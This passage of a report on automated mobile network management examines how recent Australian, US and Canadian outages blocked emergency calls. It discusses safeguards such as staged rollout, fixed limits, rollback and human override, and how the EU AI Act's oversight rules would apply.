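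A silent cell fault can create the same trap on a smaller scale. If repair software finds a cell that cannot carry calls and a reset does not help, stopping the cell from broadcasting may be the safest action. Because detectors also flag healthy cells, the software should confirm the fault with a test call before doing so.

#### Delays, and what the fallback leaves out

The fallback can also be too slow. After another Optus outage, in September 2025, an independent review by Kerry Schott found that many calls may take 40 to 60 seconds to reach another network. iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on* reports a suspicion that callers hung up before the switch finished. Some may then have redialled and restarted the wait. Schott called the failure "most troubling" and possibly a problem for the entire industry, according to TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications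 society.

During an outage in July 2026, the Australian operator Telstra first told callers to wait up to 90 seconds for another network or try a different phone, then a few hours later told them to retry immediately, according to IBTimes UK's *Telstra Outage Update*. Someone with an injured relative could hardly be expected to know which advice to follow.

The fallback carries only emergency voice calls. Ofcom points out that a text to 999 needs the sender's own network, and that deaf people can't count on the video service that connects them to 999 through an interpreter. Deaf people who lose their own operator's signal can therefore lose emergency access altogether. Telecare providers, which respond to alarms from elderly or disabled people at home, also cannot call their customers back.

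In 2026, an Australian Senate inquiry recommended that operators let customers use another network for ordinary service when their own is unavailable, according to Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra’s hands*. This would make losing one network much less serious if the others had room for the extra traffic.

### Ofcom's model of a power cut

A power cut may disable every operator's network at once, leaving users with no other network to fall back on. To estimate the effect, Ofcom asked the UK's four mobile operators in October 2024 where their masts were and how much backup power each mast had. It then modelled which homes and businesses would still have a signal from at least one network as the backup power ran out.

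About 20% of sites have backup for at least an hour. In a nationwide power cut of up to an hour, Ofcom estimates that about two thirds of people could still make an emergency call. A simplified calculation shows how so few sites can serve so many people. If a home can receive one mast from each of four operators, and each mast has an independent 20% chance of having backup, the chance that at least one still works is

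1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%

Ofcom's result is slightly higher. Real masts do not follow this simple pattern, since operators share some sites and choose where to put the batteries. Only about 5% of sites have six hours of backup, and the same formula gives 19% for that duration. Ofcom withheld its six-hour estimate as confidential.

The model can overstate the loss of service because it includes only the strongest signal from each operator, and so may miss a weaker one that would be good enough for a call. It can also understate the loss because it assumes that the remaining masts have enough capacity for everyone, and it counts buildings, which leaves out many people on rural roads.

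Ofcom estimates that giving nearly everyone emergency access during a four-hour power cut would cost about £1 billion. Four hours of backup at every site of all four operators would cost £2.2–4.4 billion. The emergency-only option is cheaper because each place needs only one working network. About 90% of UK power cuts last between three minutes and three hours, so four hours of backup would outlast most of them. Norway already requires two hours of backup, and four in rural areas.

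A software error on one network would normally leave the other three working, so users would be much better off than in a nationwide power cut. This advantage shrinks if several operators install the same faulty update from the same supplier, and it may disappear if the broken network keeps broadcasting.

### What an availability figure hides

Operators often summarise reliability as availability, the share of time that a service works. A year has 525,600 minutes, so

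minutes lost per year = 525,600 × (1 − availability)

| Availability | Time lost per year |
|---|---|
| 99% | 3.7 days |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes |
| 99.999% | 5.3 minutes |

AT&T's outage lasted at least 12 hours. A customer who was cut off for all that time would need about 137 years of uninterrupted service to average 99.999% availability.

A network can have high average availability while some places have no service. Suppose an operator has 20 million customers, and 200 of them live in a village with a single mast. If the mast is off for the whole year and everyone else has perfect service, average availability across customers is still 99.999%. Because the village barely affects this average, software that optimises it will give the village's service almost no weight. The village also has little traffic, so a fault that raises no alarm is slow to detect there.

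Reporting rules can also miss long outages in small communities. Under one FCC test, an operator must report an outage of at least 30 minutes if it could affect 900,000 user-minutes of telephone service. In a village of 200 users, an outage would have to last 75 hours to meet that test, although a shorter one might qualify under another test, for example if it affected a 911 call centre.

In May 2026, Ofcom proposed common numerical criteria for reporting mobile failures, with separate criteria for rural sites. ISPreview's *Ofcom Prep New UK Telecoms Security Reporting Rules for Mobile Networks* (2026) quotes Ofcom as saying that rural outages tend to affect wider areas with few alternatives.

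A network's average performance can also stay high while emergency calls fail. This happened in the Optus outage of September 2025, when nearly every ordinary call still went through.

### AT&T, February 2024

At 2:42 a.m. on 22 February 2024, an AT&T employee added a misconfigured piece of equipment to the live network. Company procedure required a colleague to review the change first, but nobody did. Other equipment passed the error on. At 2:45 a.m., an automatic safeguard called "protect mode" disconnected every device on AT&T's network nationwide from voice and 5G data to stop the error from spreading.

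Engineers took nearly two hours to remove the faulty equipment. Phones across the country then tried to reconnect at once and overwhelmed the registration systems, so full service did not return for at least 12 hours. Repair software that restarted every cell in a region together could cause a similar but smaller rush.

The FCC reports that the outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked more than 92 million voice calls, including over 25,000 to 911. Someone who kept redialling may account for several of those calls. The FCC does not estimate how many people were harmed.

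FirstNet, the service that AT&T runs for police, fire and ambulance crews, also failed. AT&T restored FirstNet's equipment first, by 5 a.m., but did not start notifying FirstNet users until 5:53. The US Department of Commerce's inspector general concluded in *February 2024 FirstNet Authority's NPSBN Outage Raised a Significant Risk* (2024) that the outage posed a significant risk to first responders' readiness. AT&T's 4G equipment could still broadcast public emergency alerts, so some people who could not call for help could receive warnings.

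Protect mode was an automatic safeguard that acted on the whole network without waiting for a person, though nothing in the FCC's account suggests that it used machine learning. It disconnected AT&T's users nationwide within three minutes of the original error, and recovery took half a day. The FCC does not blame protect mode for that error, and without it the damage might have spread to other systems. But the FCC does criticise AT&T for failing to prepare for the rush of reconnections afterwards.

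### Optus, September 2025

Just after midnight on 18 September 2025, Optus and its contractor Nokia began a routine firewall upgrade. They shut down key equipment without first redirecting the calls that went through it. Ordinary calls still connected by another route, but Triple Zero calls failed, according to RNZ, the New Zealand broadcaster.

During the Optus outage, 455 of 605 emergency calls in the affected areas did not connect over almost 14 hours. Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* reports that Optus and Nokia took about 13 hours to realise there was a problem, although the operations centre had received early alerts. Once Optus knew, it fixed the fault within minutes, according to AAP's *Mistakes, gaps during deadly Optus triple zero outage*. Schott told reporters that the "real tragedy" was how long the outage lasted.

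The failures were hard to see in the overall figures. If the same areas also had a million successful ordinary calls during the outage, the 455 failures would be less than 0.05% of all calls, too few to trigger most alarms. Telstra, which runs the centre that answers Triple Zero calls, did not notice the outage that day either. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that Telstra found no evidence of failed calls in its own systems. This was presumably because the calls never reached Telstra.

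A simple check on emergency calls alone could have revealed the fault much sooner. The 150 calls that connected amount to about 11 an hour. If 30 an hour were normal, such a low count would be very unlikely by chance. The check would take longer at night, when there are fewer calls, but probably not 13 hours.

Another Optus outage, on 11 September 2026, lasted 76 minutes, and 46 emergency calls failed, according to Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (2026). That is about 36 failed calls an hour, compared with 33 an hour in the 2025 outage. The two outages affected different regions at different times of day, but the far higher total in 2025 comes almost entirely from that outage's longer duration. Optus claims that its monitoring found the 2026 fault within minutes. Police checked on the callers and found nobody who needed further help.

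#### How many deaths

Reports differ on how many deaths were linked to the 2025 outage. News reports initially linked it to four. James Chisholm, a senior official in the Australian communications department, put the number at three in his *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*. In July 2026, Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* reported two, while iTnews' *Optus' 13-hour outage in 2025 lands it back in court* still reported four.

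A death "linked to" the outage was not necessarily caused by it. To establish cause, an investigator would have to show that the person or someone nearby tried to call, that the call failed, and that a successful call would have brought help in time to save them. The lower figure is more cautious, but it does not establish cause either.

The Australian regulator, ACMA, began a Federal Court case against Optus in July 2026, alleging that the company breached its emergency-call obligations 1,005 times (ACMA, 2026). The figure counts alleged breaches rather than callers, and ACMA did not mention any deaths in its announcement. The court will decide whether the allegations are true.

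### Telstra, July 2026

Telstra's outage on 8 July 2026 began at 2:50 a.m., after engineers replaced part of the equipment that keeps time across the network. When the equipment restarted, a GPS card that had reset began sending out a date in 2006. The supplier had issued bulletins calling for a software update that would have prevented this, but Telstra had not installed it, according to Michael West Media's *Audit identifies cause of Telstra’s nationwide outage* (2026), which reports the findings of an outside investigation.

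Parts of a mobile network need accurate time, so voice and data services began to fail as the wrong date spread. At the peak, the problem affected about 45% of calls and data sessions, according to Critical Comms' *Telstra outage sparks call for enforceable reliability standards*. Alarms did not alert the company, because staff monitored them only during business hours. Patrick reports in *Telstra managers realised there was trouble* that one of the first signs was a rise in internet searches for "mobile outage" at about 4:30 a.m.

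The Telstra outage also disrupted trains, because the Australian Rail Track Corporation uses Telstra's 4G network to talk to drivers. The corporation paused services, and disrupted lines were only starting to recover the next day. South Australia Police advised people in an emergency to find another mobile phone or ask neighbours for help (*Telstra outage*, 2026).

By late afternoon on 8 July, Telstra described the problem as "mostly resolved". At 9 p.m. it admitted that some Triple Zero calls were still failing because of a second fault, which came from the same software problem but needed a different fix. Telstra announced that fix the following afternoon. According to Critical Comms, 611 people who called Triple Zero received an error message.

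In the second fault, an automatic repair program that checked only whether most calls and data sessions had recovered could have recorded the repair as a success while emergency calls were still failing. The program would have to test emergency calls separately before closing the ticket.

Telstra carried out 639 welfare checks on people whose calls had failed. By 1 p.m. on 9 July, 230 people had confirmed by text that they did not need help. Telstra followed up another 402 cases by phone and referred 170 to police. Seven people said they needed help, and Telstra passed their details to the emergency services. Telstra supplied these figures, which IBTimes UK reported. They cover whether people still needed help when checked, but don't measure how many had suffered from the delay.

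The investigators later found eight more failed emergency calls. Telstra checked on those callers and reported no adverse outcomes, according to Michael West Media's *Lack of oversight, expertise drove major Telstra outage*. TelSoc reports that the last faults were not fixed until 11 July and that ACMA opened its own investigation.

### What these outages imply for automatic control

The reported causes are a configuration error at AT&T, a badly executed upgrade at Optus and a software defect at Telstra. None of these reports mentions machine learning as a cause. Optus attributed its September 2026 outage only to "equipment or system fault or failure", which is too vague to show whether machine learning was involved.

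These cases don't show that machine learning is safe, either. Comparing its failure rate with engineers' requires knowing how many changes each made and how many of those caused harm, and the published accounts don't include those numbers.

The cases support using software for some checks, none of which needs machine learning. AT&T's network accepted a change that nobody had reviewed, and a program could have blocked it until a second engineer approved it. At Optus, a program could have prevented the equipment from being shut down while it was still carrying calls. *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), an engineer's post about Schott's review on the blog Surfing Complexity, lists the choice of a procedure without rerouting among the ten mistakes. Three Nokia engineers had reviewed that procedure, so human review alone is not a reliable safeguard.

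Automation could also cause more outages by making more changes. The expected number per year is

outages = changes × probability that a change causes an outage

In a hypothetical network, engineers make 1,000 changes a year and one in 1,000 causes an outage, so they cause one outage a year. Software that makes 50,000 changes a year, with one in 20,000 causing an outage, is 20 times more reliable per change but causes 2.5 outages a year. The total harm might be lower if most of the software's changes affected only one cell, or much higher if one bad change could reach the whole network.

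The major outages at all three operators involved equipment or systems shared by large parts of the network. A wrong decision about one cell cannot cause a failure of that size, but the same error in many cells could, for example after a shared data feed fails.

If an error put 2,000 capacity cells to sleep, the coverage cells in those areas would still carry many calls, but data could become very slow. A faulty setting sent to thousands of coverage cells would be far worse, especially if the cells kept broadcasting. Phones might then stay connected to them, as some did with Optus's 3G towers in 2023, and emergency calls could fail even where another operator had a strong signal.

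## Rollback, human override and legal responsibility

Operators can limit the harm from bad automatic decisions in six ways. Before the software takes control, they can test it on recorded data or a simulated network, run it on live data without letting it act, and then release it to a few cells before the rest. They can also set fixed limits that the software may not cross. Once it is in control, an automatic check can reverse a harmful change, and an engineer can intervene.

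### Before the software controls every cell

Tests on recorded data are cheap and harm no customers, but they reveal only mistakes that are common enough to occur in the data. If a program makes a certain mistake in one decision out of 1,000, the chance that 3,000 independent test cases contain no such mistake is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

An error-free run of 3,000 cases is fairly good evidence that the true error rate is below one in 1,000. Ordinary evenings easily provide that many cases, but a month of data may include only one concert and no floods.

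A simulated network can supply the missing cases. Engineers can make a coverage cell fail, replace the load counters with zeros, or keep a capacity cell asleep after a wake command. The results are useful only if the simulation resembles the real network, which is hard to achieve even with real equipment in a laboratory.

Next, the program can run in shadow mode, beside the existing controller, receiving live data and recording what it would have done. This can expose late or missing data, which a clean recording hides. But because the program's decisions have no effect, shadow mode cannot show whether phones would have found another cell, whether the sleeping cell would have woken, or how other programs would have reacted.

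Those effects appear only when the program controls real cells, so operators start with a few and compare them with similar cells that still use the old controller. Suppose there are ten trial cells and ten comparison cells, and each cell carries 10,000 calls a day. If the new program raises the share of dropped calls from 0.4% to 0.5%, the trial cells together drop about 500 calls a day and the comparison cells about 400. Chance alone would usually produce a difference of about 30, so one day is enough to notice the problem.

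Rare failures are much harder to catch in a small trial. Suppose the program leaves a street without any signal once in every 10,000 cell-nights. A trial on 100 cells for two weeks covers 1,400 cell-nights and has only a 13% chance of including such a failure. In a network of 10,000 cells, the failure would happen about once a night.

#### When early success reduces scrutiny

The Canadian operator Rogers relied too heavily on earlier successes before its nationwide outage of 8 July 2022. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent report for the Canadian regulator, traces the outage to the sixth phase of a seven-phase core network upgrade. Rogers had first rated the work as high risk, but its risk-assessment algorithm rated the sixth phase as low risk because the earlier phases had gone well. Staff therefore did not have to test the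 change in a laboratory or seek approval from senior colleagues.

Five successes are weak evidence that the next change will succeed, even if all the changes are alike. If each had a 45% chance of failing, five in a row would still succeed about 5% of the time. The sixth phase also differed from the earlier ones because it changed how routers share information about network paths. Xona Partners considers such a change high risk regardless of earlier results.

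The same mistake is possible with cell sleep. Good results on 1,000 suburban cells do not show that a program can handle a stadium, so the operator should decide how closely to check it by how much service the next group of cells could lose.

### Fixed limits

Because some decisions are too dangerous to leave to a forecast, an operator can keep a list of cells that the software may never switch off, such as coverage cells and those serving a hospital. It can also forbid sleep during certain hours or limit how many neighbouring cells may sleep at once. A note in TM Forum's energy-saving questionnaire, which Entel Peru reproduces in its submission, allows policies defined by people to override the software's choice of cells.

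These limits work best in separate software, ideally in the base station. If the learning program enforces its own limits, one fault can compromise both its decisions and the limits on them.

Rogers had no such limit on how much routing data its core routers would accept. When staff deleted a filter from other routers, routing data flooded the core routers and crashed them within minutes. According to Xona Partners, a limit could have prevented the failure.

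The deleted filter was also a fixed limit, and staff removed it while tidying up configuration files. A list of protected cells has the same weakness, because an engineer who doesn't know why a cell is on the list may remove it. The list should therefore record the reason for each entry, and a second person should approve deletions. The operator also has to add cells when a hospital opens or a neighbouring mast closes.

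### Entel Peru's two-standard-deviation check

A separate check can overrule the daily adjustment that Entel Peru's energy-saving system makes to its sleep limits. For each important KPI, the system calculates the mean and standard deviation over the past week. The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from the mean. The system then classifies the KPI as bad if

latest value ≤ mean − 2 × standard deviation

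This formula suits download speed, where a low value is bad. For the share of calls dropped, a high value is bad, so the test has to be

latest value ≥ mean + 2 × standard deviation

In an invented example, a cell carries 10,000 calls a day. Over the past week, its daily rates of dropped calls were 0.40, 0.46, 0.34, 0.43, 0.37, 0.49 and 0.31%. The mean is 0.40% and the standard deviation is 0.06 percentage points. The limit is two standard deviations above the mean, which is 0.52%, or 52 dropped calls. If the cell drops 55 calls the next day, the system lowers the load threshold below which capacity cells may sleep, even if the learning algorithm would have kept or raised it.

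This design is sensible in two respects. The check assesses each KPI separately, so faster downloads cannot make up for dropped calls as they can in the weighted score. It can also only make the system more cautious. The system monitors neighbouring cells too.

#### What the check misses

A daily total of dropped calls may not reveal one bad hour. Suppose a capacity cell fails to wake, and 10 of the 250 calls in that hour drop instead of the usual one. The hourly drop rate is 4%, ten times the normal level, but the daily total rises only from 40 to 49, which is below the limit of 52. Even if the total had crossed the limit, the system would have responded after the harm was over.

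Like the daily score, this check misses a slow decline. If the drop rate rises by 0.005 percentage points a day, the latest value is typically only 0.02 points above the mean of the previous seven days, well within the margin of 0.12. After 100 days, the rate would have risen from 0.40% to 0.90%. Random variation might trigger the check on some of those days, but it also does so in healthy cells. A second, fixed limit, such as 0.60%, would catch the decline after about 40 days.

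Emergency calls are too few to change a cell's drop rate much. If the cell handles five a day and drops them all, its dropped calls rise from 40 to 45 a day. If the calls never connect, the drop rate does not change, because only a connected call can drop. A separate count of emergency calls helps in a large area but not in a single cell. A cell that normally handles two emergency calls a week would have to record none for 24 days before the probability of this happening by chance fell to 0.1%. A regular test call that follows the same route as an emergency call can find the fault on the same day.

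The check may also be less sensitive than the example suggests. Entel Peru describes models built from hourly data but does not say whether the standard deviation is for hourly or daily values. Hourly values vary much more than daily ones. If the cell's 10,000 calls were spread evenly over the day, chance alone would give the hourly drop rate a standard deviation of about 0.31 percentage points. The limit would then be about 1.0%, and the daily drop rate could double without crossing it.

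### Automatic rollback

Rollback returns a setting to the last value that worked well after a change has done harm. Lowering a limit by one step may not go back that far. Suppose a system raises a sleep limit by two percentage points a day, from 20% to 28%, and the damage begins at 22% but becomes visible only at 28%. One step down gives 26%, which is still harmful. To return to 20%, the system needs a record that this was the last good value. Entel Peru says its system will roll back to improve a KPI, but elsewhere describes the correction as a reduction by "some steps".

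Rollback also requires identifying which change to reverse. Rogers made several changes during the night of its outage, and its engineers suspected two of them. They concentrated first on the core routers, which had crashed, although the faulty change was on the routers that had flooded them. Energy-saving software may change thousands of settings in a night, so it should record the time, reason and old value for each change. It should also group related changes so that engineers can reverse them together.

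A rollback command only works if it can reach the equipment, so many routers can start a timer when an engineer enters a change. If the engineer does not confirm the change before the timer runs out, perhaps because the change has cut off access, the router automatically restores the old configuration. Rogers had not set this up on the routers involved, and Xona Partners considers it unclear whether it would have helped on the routers where the error began. Rogers has since introduced automatic rollback on its core routers.

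Base stations could use the same method. A new sleep limit might apply for one night. The management system would check the KPIs in the morning, and the old limit would return unless the base station received confirmation of the new one.

Even a successful rollback cannot restore a call that has already failed, and it can cause a new problem if another program has adapted to the original change. For example, if a neighbouring cell has reduced its power because a capacity cell was awake, putting the capacity cell back to sleep may leave a coverage gap. The system should therefore check the neighbouring cells as carefully after a rollback as after any other change.

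### Three forms of human control

People can approve each action before it happens, supervise the software with the power to veto its actions, or set goals and limits in advance.

Approving every action is impossible for cell sleep. A network of 10,000 cells that decides every quarter of an hour makes

10,000 × 96 = 960,000 decisions a day

Reviewing every decision for ten seconds would take about 2,670 hours, or a full working day for more than 330 engineers. Most of these decisions leave the cell as it is, but if each cell switches off and on once a night, there are still 20,000 changes to review. At the same speed, that would take seven engineers almost a full working day. Ten seconds is also too short to judge whether a forecast is plausible.

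Fault repairs, by contrast, are few enough for engineers to review. TM Forum's report lists 63,054 radio faults for Globe, or about 207 a day. About 67 a day remain after excluding power failures, which usually need a generator or a technician rather than a new setting. Two engineers could spend ten minutes on each. Major repairs, such as restoring old software on hundreds of cells, are much rarer, so an operator has time to approve them.

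With a veto, the software announces what it will do and goes ahead unless someone objects. This works for plans made well in advance. In the afternoon, the energy-saving program could publish a map of the cells it will put to sleep that night, and an engineer who knows about a street party could take the nearby cells off the schedule. But unlike an action that needs approval, the plan goes ahead even if nobody looks at the map, so a veto gives little protection at 3 a.m. if no one is on duty in the control room.

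Setting goals and limits in advance is the only form of control fast enough for cell sleep, but it depends on engineers foreseeing what could go wrong. If they specify a minimum average speed but forget emergency calls, the software may meet its goal while those calls fail.

An operator can combine the three, for example like this:

| Action | Suitable control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Put one capacity cell to sleep | Limits in advance | There are too many decisions, and the cell can wake again quickly |
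| Apply a new sleep schedule to a region | Veto | An engineer has hours to look at it, and an error could affect many cells |
| Reset a coverage cell while its capacity cells sleep | Approval, unless the capacity cells wake first | Users may lose all signal from their operator |
| Change settings on hundreds of coverage cells | Approval, then release in stages | One error could cut off a whole region |

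### What TM Forum's scores reward

Software scores higher on the questionnaires behind the autonomy scale when people are removed from decisions. In the energy-saving version, it gets the top score for choosing a solution if it does so without human intervention, and the next score down if it needs human confirmation. It gets the top score for execution if it acts "without human supervision".

The same pattern appears in seven of the questionnaire's nine questions, which carry 75% of the total weight. In each, the second-highest answer involves more work by people than the top one. On data collection, an operator loses marks if people have to check data quality, even though such a check could catch the failed data feed in the earlier example.

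Fault management follows similar rules, with one exception. For finding a fault, proposing repairs and choosing one, TM Forum's highest-scoring answer is that the system does this automatically, and the next answer down includes "Manual confirmation is required". For the goals themselves, such as the maximum time a site may be out of service, even the highest-scoring answer requires people to confirm the targets and policies.

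Neither questionnaire covers how quickly an engineer can stop the software or how often a rollback restores service. An operator can improve its score by removing an approval step, without having to show that anything else protects customers.

#### The case for removing confirmation

The industry has good reason to want fewer approvals, since waiting for a person can prolong an outage and people make mistakes. After its outage, Rogers automated parts of its change process to prevent manual errors. Xona Partners supports this but advises regular audits so that the automation does not cause another outage.

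Whether to wait for approval depends on how reliable the diagnosis is. Suppose software wants to reset a cell, which takes it off the air for five minutes, and an engineer needs 15 minutes to review the request. The engineer stops 80% of unnecessary resets and approves all the necessary ones. Two cases with different chances that the cell is really faulty give these results:

| Chance that the cell is faulty | Expected service lost by waiting | Expected service saved by the review |
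|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.4 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| 90% | 13.5 minutes | 0.4 minutes |

The lower chance matches the earlier example of a detector that flags mostly healthy cells, where review is worthwhile. If a failed test call has already confirmed the fault, waiting for review does far more harm than good. An operator can therefore justify removing a confirmation step by showing that its diagnoses are accurate.

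### How human override fails

#### Habit and lost skills

An engineer who approves 200 proposals a shift, of which one in 500 is harmful, will see a harmful one about every two and a half shifts. After hundreds of good proposals, people naturally look less closely, a tendency researchers call automation bias. An operator can measure it by adding a few proposals it knows to be wrong, blocking them from taking effect, and counting how many the engineers reject.

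Engineers also lose practice as software takes over their work. Globe's figures include 60 faults in ten months on the links between base stations and the core network, or about 72 a year. If 30 engineers shared them equally, each would handle one about every five months. If software handled 95% of them, each engineer would handle one about every eight years, and the faults left to engineers would probably be the hardest.

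Regular drills can maintain engineers' skills, but only if they are realistic. Rogers held drills before its outage, but they did not reveal that staff lacked a backup way to communicate. Xona Partners recommends going beyond "tabletop" exercises, in which people talk through an imaginary incident. A useful drill for autonomous software would be to switch it off in one region for a shift and let engineers run the cells themselves.

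#### Floods of alarms

When a shared component fails, thousands of pieces of equipment may raise alarms within minutes, and the alarm that identifies the cause is easy to overlook. Xona Partners recommends software that suppresses unnecessary alarms for each type of change, and Rogers has since installed it. This helps engineers concentrate, but the filter has to be independent of the program that made the change. Otherwise, a program that wrongly classifies a cell's silence as normal may also hide the alarm that would reveal the mistake.

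#### Control that depends on the failed network

At Rogers, the engineers' remote access to the equipment ran over the same core network that had failed. The company's operations centre had no backup connection from another provider, so staff had to travel to remote sites to reach the routers. Many also used Rogers phones and could not call one another. The company took nearly five hours to send SIM cards from other operators to its remote sites.

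Without the error logs, engineers needed about 14 hours to find the cause. The outage began before 5 a.m. and lasted until 7 a.m. the next day, and more than 12 million customers lost service. People made the original change, and Xona Partners does not mention machine learning as a cause. But engineers trying to stop an autonomous program would face the same problem, because they would also need a working connection to the equipment.

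Rogers has since built a separate management network and bought backup connections from other providers. According to *Telecom* (2024), a letter from the Canadian regulator, the CRTC, these measures addressed the cause of the outage, and Rogers confirmed that it had carried out the additional recommendations.

### What a cell should do when its controller is silent

A cell that loses contact with its control software can either keep its current state or switch to a default one. For a capacity cell, the safer default is usually to wake, because a sleeping cell that keeps its current state may stay asleep until someone visits the site.

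Every sleep command could have an expiry time. The controller might let a cell sleep for 30 minutes, then renew the command. If the renewal does not arrive, the base station wakes the cell and applies a simple local rule. At the earlier estimate of about 5 cents per cell per hour, keeping 2,000 capacity cells on for six hours would cost about €600, which is very little compared with the harm of leaving even a few cells asleep when they are needed. The base stations should wake the cells at slightly different times to avoid moving many phones at once.

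When a power cut leaves a site running on its backup battery, a better default is to leave the capacity cells asleep unless the coverage cell is full. Waking them drains the battery sooner and may shorten the time during which people can make emergency calls.

A coverage cell that loses its energy-saving controller should normally stay on, because it can still carry calls. But if it also loses the core network, it can keep phones from switching to another network for emergency calls, as Optus's 3G towers did in 2023. When Rogers's core network went down, its radio network stayed on, and only some newer phones switched automatically to other networks for emergency calls. A coverage cell that has lost the core should stop broadcasting once it has confirmed that emergency calls cannot get through. A brief interruption should not trigger this, because shutting down many cells at once could itself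 cause an outage.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes extensive duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including those intended as a "safety component" in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The Act applies to machine learning but not to software that only follows rules written entirely by people. It therefore does not cover a fixed threshold rule that leaves a village without a signal, even though a learned policy could cause the same harm.

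According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, a system is high-risk in this category only if it meets three conditions:

- Its intended use is as a safety component.
- It serves the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or another listed service, such as electricity supply.
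- A national government has designated the company that uses it as a "critical entity".

The same program could therefore be high-risk at one mobile operator and not at another. An operator does not have to tell its supplier that it is a critical entity, but it can require compliance in its purchasing documents.

#### Is cell-sleep software a safety component?

The European Commission's draft guidelines suggest that much of the AI operators use for energy saving and fault management is not a safety component. Their examples of systems without a direct safety function include AI that optimises a network, predicts its load or manages trouble tickets. McCann FitzGerald explains that a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and that software for improving efficiency or cost does not qualify.

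A program that controls the network could still arguably count as a safety component, because the Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people's health and safety. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that the consequences of a malfunction can make a system a safety component, whatever its stated purpose. If a program wrongly switches off the only cell that reaches a street, someone there may be unable to call an ambulance.

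The draft's road traffic examples make the question harder. They classify software that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not software that only analyses traffic without directly triggering changes. For a related system that communicates with road users, the European Commission lists obstructing ambulances as one danger of a malfunction. A program that puts radio cells to sleep also acts directly, and its errors can also delay an ambulance. Yet the telecoms example does not distinguish between network optimisation software that advises and software that acts.

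Independent safeguards may affect whether software counts as high-risk. In the draft, software that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline is not high-risk, partly because separate safety systems continue to work without it. An operator could make a similar argument if a fixed rule in the base station wakes cells whenever the learned program fails. The argument would be weaker for a program that can reset coverage cells or change their settings without such protection.

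Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), most energy-saving and fault-isolation software for mobile networks would probably fall outside the high-risk category. This could change, because the guidelines are still a draft and are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the AI Act.

#### What Article 14 would require

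If such software did count as high-risk, Article 14 would require its supplier to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They would have to be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, disregard, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The article mentions automation bias, so a person who approves everything by habit would not provide the intended oversight.

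Article 14 does not require human approval of every action. An operator could let software control cell sleep within fixed limits, as long as trained staff monitored it and could intervene. If stopping the software left 2,000 cells asleep, the stop function would also have to wake them or switch them to a simple local rule to reach a safe state.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties for critical infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new date is fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready.

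High-risk systems already in use before that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems used by public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, according to McCann FitzGerald. An operator that installs a cell-sleep program in 2026 might therefore never have to comply. What counts as a significant change is less clear for software that keeps learning. Daily adjustments to its sleep limits probably would not count, but giving it control of coverage cells might.

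### Duties that already apply

Telecoms law already makes operators responsible for keeping services available, whether a person, a fixed rule or a learned policy causes a failure. The European Electronic Communications Code, a 2018 EU directive applied through national law, requires member states to ensure that voice providers take "all necessary measures" for uninterrupted access to emergency services. It also requires the fullest possible availability of voice and internet services during a catastrophic network breakdown. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, also requires operators to manage risks and report significant incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours.

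Outage notification rules vary by country. When Rogers's network failed in 2022, Canada had no rule requiring Rogers to tell the companies that run the 911 network, and Rogers took almost four hours to do so. Later that year, the FCC adopted a rule in the United States requiring notification within 30 minutes of discovering an outage that could affect 911. Canada has since introduced an interim rule requiring operators to inform the regulator within two hours of becoming aware of a major outage.

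A deadline that starts when the operator discovers a fault gives little protection against a silent cell fault, which may go unnoticed for days. Availability duties apply even before discovery, but a regulator still has to establish what went wrong and whether the operator took reasonable precautions. For autonomous software, the regulator needs records of the data the software received, the action it took, the limits in force at the time and any attempt by an engineer to overrule it.
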